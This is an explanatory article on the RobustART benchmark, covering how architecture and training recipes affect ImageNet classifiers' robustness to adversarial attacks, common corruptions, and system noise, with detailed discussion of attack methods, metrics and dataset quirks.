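# How Architecture and Training Shape the Robustness of ImageNet Classifiers to Adversarial, Natural and System Noise

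## Image classifiers, three kinds of noise, and two causes to separate

An image classifier is a program that names the thing in a picture, choosing from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. A network that classifies ordinary test photographs well can still fail when a picture changes in a way that a person would overlook or easily allow for. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. It depends on both the network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its operations, and how the network is trained. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong et al., 2021) sets out to measure what each contributes. Its benchmark, RobustART, covers 49 human-designed networks, about 1,200 networks sampled from larger ones, and 11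 training techniques, all on the ImageNet dataset.

### ImageNet and what a classifier computes

ImageNet-1K is the version of ImageNet that researchers use for classification. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they assembled it for a yearly competition from photographs found through Flickr and other search engines, giving each photograph one of 1,000 labels. The labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and the organisers chose them so that no class is an ancestor of another. ImageNet (2015) lists 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, along with 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withhold the test labels, so RobustART and most other work use the 50,000 validation images as their "test" images.

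To a network, a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The classifier $f$ turns this list $x$ into 1,000 scores, one per class, and a final step (softmax) rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_c$. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images for which the prediction matches the label. Noise causes an error when it raises a wrong class's score above the right one's, and very little noise is enough if the two scores were already close.

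ImageNet's labels are imperfect. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class, though only one answer counts as correct. They also found that the "canoe" class has mainly canoes in its training images but only kayaks in its validation images. Some errors on clean images therefore come from the dataset, so a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two networks deserves little weight.

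### Three families of network

Every layer of a vision network combines information at one location in the image, between locations, or both. Architecture families differ mainly in how they combine information between locations (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021, *MLP-Mixer*).

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. For a single input channel, a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, whatever the size of the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares this with a fully connected layer, which needs 256 weights per output for an image of only 16 × 16. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, shifting the image by two pixels shifts the filter's responses by two pixels. Many CNNs also pool neighbouring responses by replacing them with their maximum or average, which gives some tolerance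 to small local distortions. The standard example of a CNN is ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its grid of responses shrinks in stages from 112 × 112 to 7 × 7, and each position in the later grids depends on a larger part of the image. The network then averages over all positions and computes the 1,000 scores. ResNet also has shortcuts that add the input $x$ of a group of layers to the group's output, giving $F(x) + x$, so the layers only have to learn a correction to $x$. In a 34-layer network, these shortcuts cut the error on ImageNet from 28.5% to 25.0%.

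A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the picture into patches. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues proposed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), a 224 × 224 picture becomes a sequence of 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels each. The network converts each patch into a vector, adds a second vector that marks its position, and puts one extra vector at the front whose final state is used for classification. Self-attention layers then turn each vector into a weighted mixture of information from all of them, with weights that depend on the picture's content, so any patch can affect any other from the first layer on. Between the attention layers, a small fully connected network processes each vector separately. However, a ViT has to learn from data most of what convolution builds in, such as the special relevance of neighbouring pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs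 trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, and that training on 14 to 300 million images removed the deficit.

An MLP-Mixer also works on patches but has neither convolution nor attention. It represents the image as a table with one row per patch and one column per feature, 196 by 768 in Mixer-B/16. One small fully connected network processes every column, mixing information across patches, and another processes every row, mixing the features within a patch. These two steps alternate through the layers, and the classifier then receives an average over the patches. Unlike attention weights, the weights that combine patches are the same for every image once training ends. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that their design can be described as a very unusual CNN with filters as large as the whole image, so the boundaries between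 these families are not sharp.

People designed all of these by hand. Neural architecture search automates the work, and *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) divides it into a search space (the set of networks the procedure may pick from), a search strategy for exploring it, and a quick way to estimate a candidate's performance without training it in full. One way to avoid that training is to use a supernet, a single large network with shared weights from which many smaller ones can be extracted. Tang and colleagues trained three supernets and sampled from them to get hundreds of networks that differ in, say, depth or filter size but share a training run, rather than to find the best network.

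### What a training recipe contains

The training recipe is everything engineers choose apart from the architecture. It includes the data and the augmentation, meaning random changes to the training pictures such as crops, flips and colour shifts. It also includes the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of pictures, and the schedule, which sets how long training lasts and how large the adjustments are at each stage. The recipe also includes regularisation, meaning methods that keep a network from memorising its training set, such as weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

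Training recipes differ a great deal. Kaiming He and colleagues trained ResNet on the 1.28 million ImageNet images using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with batches of 256 and a weight decay of 0.0001, for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the data. For the ViT, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, batches of 4,096 and a weight decay of 0.1, and their largest training set held 303 million images. They also trained their ResNet baselines with Adam, but still cautioned that schedule, optimiser and weight decay could affect how efficient each architecture appeared.

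### Adversarial, natural and system noise

Adversarial noise is a small change to an image, computed to make a model misclassify it. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the correct class's score, then change all the values accordingly at once. One of RobustART's tests limited the change in each value to at most 0.5/255, half the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary stored photograph. A WideResNet-101, a large CNN, withstood 36.6% of these attacks.

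Natural noise is image corruption or an unusual real photograph that does not depend on the model being tested. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists weather changes, damaged sensors and deformed objects among the sources of natural noise. A street scene in falling snow is a simple example.

System noise comes from differences in the software or hardware that prepares the picture or runs the model. Suppose a company trains its classifier on photographs that one library shrinks by averaging neighbouring pixels, then ships it in a phone app that shrinks them by keeping the nearest pixel. The network will receive different pixel values in the app than it would have in training, even for the same photograph.

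Tang and colleagues compare the three as follows.

| | Depends on the model | People notice it | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Natural noise | No | Yes | Often |
| System noise | No | No | Often |

The table simplifies a little. ImageNet-A, one of RobustART's sets of natural images, does depend on one model, because it consists of unmodified photographs that are hard for a ResNet-50 (the 50-layer ResNet). Any ResNet-50 therefore starts at a disadvantage on it. Rarity also means something different for adversarial noise, because an attacker chooses when to attack and what to target. System noise is the easiest of the three to miss because it needs no attacker, leaves no visible trace, and never appears when a developer tests with the same software used in training.

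### Why published models cannot settle the question

Testing a downloaded CNN against a downloaded ViT can't show which architecture is more robust, because the two also differ in training recipe, and either difference could explain the result. Statisticians call this confounding. Tang and colleagues observe that most of the ViTs in earlier comparisons were trained with heavy augmentation, while the CNNs were not.

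Their own figures show how far this can mislead. They trained ViT-B/16, the base-sized ViT with 16 × 16 patches, once with the plain recipe they applied to nearly all architectures (the aligned recipe) and once with a recipe tuned for transformers, which adds techniques such as Mixup, the blending of pairs of training pictures. On corrupted images, with a score on which higher is better, the ViT reached 30.0 with the aligned recipe and 41.5 with the tuned one. ResNet-50 with the aligned recipe reached 41.4. Someone who compared the tuned ViT with this ResNet would report a tie. Writing $R$ for the score, the tie splits into two parts:

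$$\underbrace{R(\text{ViT, tuned}) - R(\text{ViT, aligned})}_{\text{recipe: } +11.5} \;+\; \underbrace{R(\text{ViT, aligned}) - R(\text{ResNet, aligned})}_{\text{architecture: } -11.4} \;=\; 0.1$$

Comparing finished models hides two large effects that cancel each other out. A better training recipe also doesn't help against every kind of noise. The tuned recipe raised the ViT's clean accuracy from 66.7% to 75.1%, but among the images it classified correctly, the share it still got right under every attack in RobustART's set, at the smallest perturbation sizes, fell from 22.3% to 18.7%.

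One remedy is to fix the training recipe and vary the architecture. Tang and colleagues did this for the 49 human-designed networks, using the same augmentation and at most 100 passes through the data. A little confounding remains because they used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for transformers and MLP-Mixers, which fail to train with the SGD that suits CNNs. A more serious problem is that one recipe may not suit every architecture equally well. Mixer-B/16 reached 62.6% clean accuracy under the aligned recipe, whereas Tolstikhin and colleagues got 76.4% from the same architecture, also on ImageNet alone, with stronger regularisation. Liu and colleagues object to RobustART on this ground, arguing that aligned training isolates the contribution of each component but produces models well below the best available. Their objection makes the rankings less useful for choosing a model to deploy, but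 it does not affect the narrower finding about how architectures compare under that one recipe.

The other remedy is to keep the architecture fixed and switch a single technique on or off. Training every network with and without all 11 techniques would have taken too many resources, so Tang and colleagues picked a few typical networks for each, including ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16. The whole difference in robustness can then be attributed to the technique, but only for the network tested. For example, replacing SGD with AdamW made the lightweight CNN MobileNetV3 more robust but usually made ResNets less robust. Tang and colleagues call architecture and training "orthogonal" factors, which is true in the sense that an experimenter can set each independently, but their effects do not simply add up.

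### Benchmarks before RobustART

Earlier benchmarks mostly compared defences against attacks. Libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox supplied ready-made attacks but no results to compare. Contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 ranked defences, but only those that existed at the deadline. DEEPSEC, from 2019, combined 16 attacks with 13 defences. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) repeat the criticism that DEEPSEC averaged results over attacks, when a real attacker would use whichever works best. Their benchmark, *RobustBench*, runs a fixed and strong set of attacks on every submitted model and publishes a running leaderboard. Tang and colleagues describe it as limited to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose 32 × 32 images have about a fiftieth as many pixels as a 224 × 224 image. That description is out of date, since RobustBench now has ImageNet leaderboards too.

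A ranking of defences gives little information about architecture because each entry uses a different network and training recipe. Su and colleagues addressed architecture more directly by comparing the adversarial robustness of 18 ImageNet models, and it appeared to matter more than size. But they did not control for training, and Tang and colleagues point out that this may have exaggerated the role of architecture. RobustART controlled for training across a much larger set of networks and tested natural and system noise as well as adversarial attacks.

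## How each kind of robustness is measured

Which of two networks counts as more robust depends on the test images and the scoring method. Tang and colleagues measure adversarial robustness with computed attacks and robustness to natural noise with four existing datasets. For system noise, they record accuracy under different decoders and resizing methods, along with its standard deviation.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

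Suppose that a classifier $f$ gives an image $x$ its correct label $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as an image $z$ that meets three conditions:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq y, \qquad \|z-x\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d$$

A wrong class must get the highest score, the change must stay within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and all $d$ pixel values must stay between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness).

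The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker can change every value a little under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, or change a few values a lot under an $\ell_1$ limit.

Tang and colleagues give three budgets per norm in their appendix. The figures in brackets show how much each value would change, in brightness levels of 1/255, if an attacker spread the budget evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image.

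| Norm | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5/255 (0.5) | 2/255 (2) | 8/255 (8) |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 (0.33) | 2 (1.3) | 8 (5.3) |
| $\ell_1$ | 100 (0.17) | 400 (0.68) | 1,600 (2.7) |

Their main text, unlike the appendix, lists 0.5, 2 and 8 as the $\ell_1$ budgets and gives no $\ell_2$ budgets, although three of the attacks use the $\ell_2$ norm. The appendix is almost certainly right, and the main text probably has "$\ell_1$" where "$\ell_2$" belongs. An $\ell_1$ budget of 8, spread evenly across the image, would change each pixel value by about a hundredth of a brightness level. It would also be redundant, because the $\ell_1$ norm of a change is never smaller than its $\ell_2$ norm, so every change within an $\ell_1$ budget of 8 is also within an $\ell_2$ budget of 8.

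### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

To find an adversarial example, an attacker picks a loss $L$ that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. This is usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses this gradient once:

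$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker raises each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ if its gradient entry is positive and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ if the entry is negative. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no other change within the $\ell_\infty$ budget could raise it more. The increase would be $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average absolute value of the gradient's entries. At RobustART's smallest budget, this comes to about $295m$, even though no value moves by more than half a brightness level. The effects of random changes of the same size on the loss mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a CNN, on an ImageNet picture with an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.007.

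The loss of a deep network is not linear, so the best direction at $x$ may no longer be best a short distance away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM's designers aimed for speed rather than the best possible attack. In RobustART, Tang and colleagues describe FGSM as a step towards the class that the network considers least likely, which is a different attack from the formula above. Their FGSM figures are hard to interpret without knowing which version they ran.

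Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient there, moves by the step size $\alpha$, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which replaces the result with the nearest permitted image. For $\ell_\infty$, projection means clipping each value to the permitted range. With a budget of 2 brightness levels, a value of 100 in the original image stays between 98 and 102. The attack then repeats these steps from the new image, recomputing the gradient each time so it can adjust as the slope of the loss changes.

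Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better solutions. Their evidence came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, both sets of tiny images. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can overestimate robustness badly, which they attributed to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. RobustART's PGD takes 20 steps of $3\varepsilon/40$, so under $\ell_\infty$ it can move a pixel value by at most $1.5\varepsilon$. The permitted range is $2\varepsilon$ wide, so a value that starts at one edge cannot reach the other.

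Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove such dependence on settings. It combines four attacks, two of which use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points during 100 iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

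One of the two Auto-PGD attacks uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the classifier's raw scores:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i\neq y} f_i(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score, so the loss becomes positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time, and it tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

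FAB, another component, searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign the image to a wrong class, again trying nine targets. The last component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help the attack, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues run the four attacks in sequence, applying each only to the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

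### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't guide an attack correctly, so the network looks more robust than it is. For example, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is $p_y - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for every other class. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all these numbers are close to 0. Computer arithmetic may then round the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. Multiplying all 1,000 scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein reversed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by dividing its scores by a constant, and PGD then broke many more images. DLR avoids the problem because a constant factor cancels between its numerator and denominator.

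Some defences produce masking by design, and researchers call the result obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which it arises:

- an operation without a usable derivative breaks the gradient;
- random changes to the network or its input make the gradient vary from run to run;
- repeated passes through a network make the gradient explode or vanish.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found obfuscated gradients in 7 of 9 defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and showed how to get around each type of obfuscation.

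An ensemble helps because its members fail for different reasons, as Croce and Hein's results for four published defences show. The first three networks, from Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al., classify CIFAR-10 images, and the fourth, from Engstrom et al., classifies ImageNet images. Each figure is the percentage of all test images that the network still classifies correctly.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
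|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Engstrom (ImageNet) | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |

Testing Pang's network with the cross-entropy attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 89.5%, although its true robust accuracy is zero. FAB doesn't fool Xiao's network on any image, while Square Attack, which has the least information, is the most effective single attack. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong sign of masking when black-box attacks, which only observe a network's outputs, succeed where white-box attacks, which have full access, fail. The four attacks together fool Xiao's network on more images than Square Attack alone, because they succeed on partly different images. The three gradient-based attacks give nearly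 the same robust accuracy on Engstrom's network, which shows no sign of masking.

AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks with no random component, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack still cannot prove that a network is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a popular checklist of five warning signs also misses some cases of gradient masking. RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack handles them reliably. The ordinary networks in RobustART have none of these features, though very confident predictions can still weaken attacks based on cross-entropy.

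### Turning attacks into a score

RobustART uses nine attacks. Five are FGSM, AutoAttack, and PGD under each of the three norms. The other four are MIM, which is PGD with momentum carried over from earlier steps; two $\ell_2$ attacks, DDN and C&W; and a transfer attack, which uses adversarial images computed on a different network.

For a single attack $a$, Tang and colleagues define adversarial robustness (AR) as the share of correctly classified clean images that stay correct after the attack. Writing $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ for a function that equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise,

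$$\text{AR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)\,\mathbf{1}\big(f(a(x_i))=y_i\big)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the predicted label. Worst-case attack robustness (WCAR) requires the image to survive every attack in a set $A$:

$$\text{WCAR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)\prod_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big(f(a(x_i))=y_i\big)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)}$$

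When robust accuracy and WCAR use the same attacks, they have the same numerator, but the denominator of robust accuracy is the total number of test images, including those the network misclassifies without any attack.

For example, a network might correctly classify images 1 to 8 in a set of ten. One attack causes it to misclassify images 1, 2 and 3, and another causes it to misclassify images 3, 4 and 5. Under each attack, five of the eight are still classified correctly, so AR is 62.5% for both. Only images 6, 7 and 8 are classified correctly under both attacks, so WCAR is 3/8, or 37.5%, and robust accuracy is 3/10, or 30%. Averaging over attacks, as DEEPSEC did, would give 62.5% and hide the lower worst-case result.

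Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy multiplied by WCAR, here 80% × 37.5%. The same multiplication, applied to RobustART's results at the small budgets, changes a ranking:

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | WCAR | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, aligned | 66.7% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16, tuned | 75.1% | 18.7% | 14.0% |
| Mixer-B/16, aligned | 62.6% | 19.9% | 12.4% |

The Mixer is more robust than the tuned ViT when measured by WCAR, but less robust when measured by robust accuracy. The tuned recipe also came with a larger drop in WCAR than in robust accuracy, which fell by less than one point. WCAR suits a study of how easily attacks turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Robust accuracy would matter more to someone deploying a classifier under attack, because it also counts images misclassified before the attack as errors.

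Tang and colleagues call WCAR a "lower bound" on robustness under multiple attacks, which is true in the sense that it can't exceed the AR of any attack in the set. But it is an upper bound on robustness to a perfect attacker, because an untried attack might break more images. Computing that robustness exactly is impractical, and Croce and colleagues note that for $\ell_p$ budgets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certification methods can prove true lower bounds, but these are often far too low.

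Networks without adversarial training are also hard to tell apart by score except at small budgets. Under the aligned recipe, ViT-B/16 has a WCAR of 22.3% at the small budgets, 0.06% at the middle ones and zero at the large ones, and Mixer-B/16 drops in the same way.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). The corruptions fall into four groups: pixel noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, giving 75 altered versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions,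 because the benchmark should test how networks handle unfamiliar ones.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early CNN. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 75%, which add up to 240, and AlexNet's add up to 400. The corruption error for fog is then 240/400, or 60%. If the other 14 corruptions also averaged 60%, the mCE would be 60% and the ImageNet-C score, one minus the mCE, would be 40%. This score is not an accuracy and can even be negative. SqueezeNet, a small CNN, has an mCE of 104.4%, so its score is −4.4%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives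 extra weight to mistakes on the corruptions that AlexNet handles well.

RobustART's ImageNet-C scores look odd beside the original ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, which gives a score of 23.3. Tang and colleagues report 41.4 for a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy. They may have reported plain average accuracy on the corrupted images, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. A rough estimate supports this. Hendrycks and Dietterich also publish a relative mCE, which uses the increase in error over clean images in place of the error itself, and for ResNet-50 it is 105.0%. Let $R$ and $A$ be the average errors of ResNet-50 and AlexNet on corrupted images, with clean errors of 23.9% and 43.5%. Treating the average of the ratios as a ratio of averages gives

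$$\frac{R}{A} \approx 0.767, \qquad \frac{R-23.9}{A-43.5} \approx 1.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A \approx 77,\; R \approx 59$$

The plain accuracy of the original ResNet-50 would thus be about 41%, very close to RobustART's figure. Differences in image processing could also affect the scores. Tang and colleagues generated their own copy of ImageNet-C, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which reports plain average error alongside mCE, mentions that researchers have used slightly different pipelines. RobustART's scores are comparable with one another, but not with an mCE from another paper.

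Unlike WCAR, the ImageNet-C score also improves with clean accuracy. ResNet-50's relative mCE is above 100%, which means corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images mostly reflected better accuracy in general. The same caution applies to RobustART's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which score 41.4 and 30.0 under the aligned recipe and have clean accuracies of 76.3% and 66.7%. If the scores are indeed plain accuracies, corruption lowers the ResNet's accuracy by 34.9 points and the ViT's by 36.7, so most of the gap already existed on clean images.

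ImageNet-P tests whether a prediction stays the same under small changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of perturbation. In one kind, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the prediction changes:

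$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big(f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big) \neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\Big)$$

If a classifier's prediction changes three times over a sequence of 31 frames, its flip probability is 3/30, or 10%. For noise, the formula compares each frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous one, because the noisy frames do not form a continuous movement. When the picture's scale shifted gradually, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

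Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's flip probability by AlexNet's. Tang and colleagues average the raw flip probability over the perturbations and negate it so that higher is better. Their ViT-B/16 scores −0.099 under the aligned recipe, which means its prediction flips in about one comparison out of ten. The measure doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that gives every frame the same label gets a perfect score. ImageNet-P results are therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy.

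### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and the ResNet-50 filter

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected candidates from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and filtered them with two ResNet-50s. They discarded a picture if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and selected clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 made the shortlist and 80 entered the dataset.

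The ImageNet-A score is ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people reach about 90%, and typical classifiers do at least as well on normal ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes. DenseNet-121, a CNN that was not used in the filtering, gets about 2% on ImageNet-A.

ResNet-50's disadvantage on ImageNet-A comes from the filter used to select the images. The two networks used for filtering score near zero by construction, and a newly trained ResNet-50 will probably repeat many of their mistakes. Tang and colleagues report 2.1% for ResNet-50 and 3.8% for ViT-B/16, although the ResNet is almost ten points more accurate on clean images. Part of the ViT's lead may exist only because its mistakes differ from those of the filtering networks. DenseNet-121 scores as low as ResNet-50, which suggests that either the disadvantage is small or other CNNs share it, but these figures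 can't show which. The filter can also distort comparisons between training recipes for ResNet-50. A technique that only changes which images the network gets wrong could raise its ImageNet-A accuracy without making it more accurate on unusual photographs in general.

ImageNet-O tests whether a network becomes less confident when a picture belongs to none of the 1,000 classes it can choose from. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had wrongly assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, which again puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. An evaluator mixes the 2,000 ImageNet-O pictures with pictures from the 1,000 classes and flags every picture for which the network's highest probability falls below a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that come from ImageNet-O, and recall is the share of ImageNet-O pictures that are flagged. Varying the threshold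 produces a curve of precision against recall, and the score is the area under that curve (AUPR).

Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the proportion of out-of-distribution images in the test set. ImageNet-O has 2,000 of these, tested alongside 10,000 ordinary validation images from 200 ImageNet classes, so chance is 16.7%. RobustART's ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 score 18.5% and 17.6% under the aligned recipe, barely better than chance, so small differences on this dataset mean little.

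ImageNet-O is also not a fair test of networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, ImageNet-22K, because its pictures come from that collection. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against testing such networks on it because the task becomes trivial. RobustART pre-trains networks on the same collection, which it calls ImageNet-21K, so the ImageNet-O gains it reports from this pre-training are not evidence of better robustness.

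## Human-designed architectures under one training recipe

Tang and colleagues used the aligned recipe to train 49 human-designed networks, including lightweight CNNs meant for phones, WideResNets, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. At comparable sizes, the transformers did best on adversarial noise, followed by the Mixers and then the CNNs. On natural and system noise, the CNNs did best and the Mixers worst. If the training was not fully equal across networks, some of these differences may not come from architecture.

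### The aligned recipe and its limits

Training lasts up to 100 passes through ImageNet, or about 128 million pictures counting repeats, with standard augmentation. The learning rate, which scales every adjustment to the weights, follows a cosine schedule. In its basic form, the rate at step $t$ out of $T$ is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The rate starts at $\eta_0$, reaches half of that at the midpoint and ends near zero, so the last adjustments are very fine.

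The recipe also includes label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to $1-\alpha+\alpha/1000$ and raises the target for each of the other 999 classes from 0 to $\alpha/1000$. With the common choice $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Making the network's scores ever more extreme then no longer reduces the training loss, which lowers the risk of gradient masking from overconfident predictions.

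The optimiser, learning rate and weight decay are not the same for all 49 networks. CNNs use SGD, which multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. Transformers and Mixers use AdamW, which keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and updates the weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\delta} + \lambda w\right)$$

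where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives weights with small gradients steps of about the same size as the others. A given learning rate therefore means something different under each rule, and Tang and colleagues set it separately, along with the weight decay. Input size also varies within one family, since the larger EfficientNets take larger pictures.

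The difference in optimiser probably doesn't explain why transformers beat ResNets on adversarial noise. AdamW usually made ResNets less robust in Tang and colleagues' tests, so training everything with it would more likely have widened the gap. The aligned recipe does seem to disadvantage MobileNetV3, which gained from AdamW.

A larger worry is that a different recipe, applied just as uniformly, might give different results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard versions of 19 CNNs with the same architectures trained under three newer recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which last 600, 300 and 100 epochs (passes through the data). All three use heavier augmentation, more advanced optimisers and an objective that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The paper measures adversarial robustness as accuracy under FGSM and PGD divided by clean accuracy.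 The average was 0.12 for the standard versions, 0.47 for A1, 0.41 for A2 and 0.32 for A3. The paper's size-matched CNNs and transformers averaged 0.11 and 0.20, so changing the recipe made a bigger difference than changing the family.

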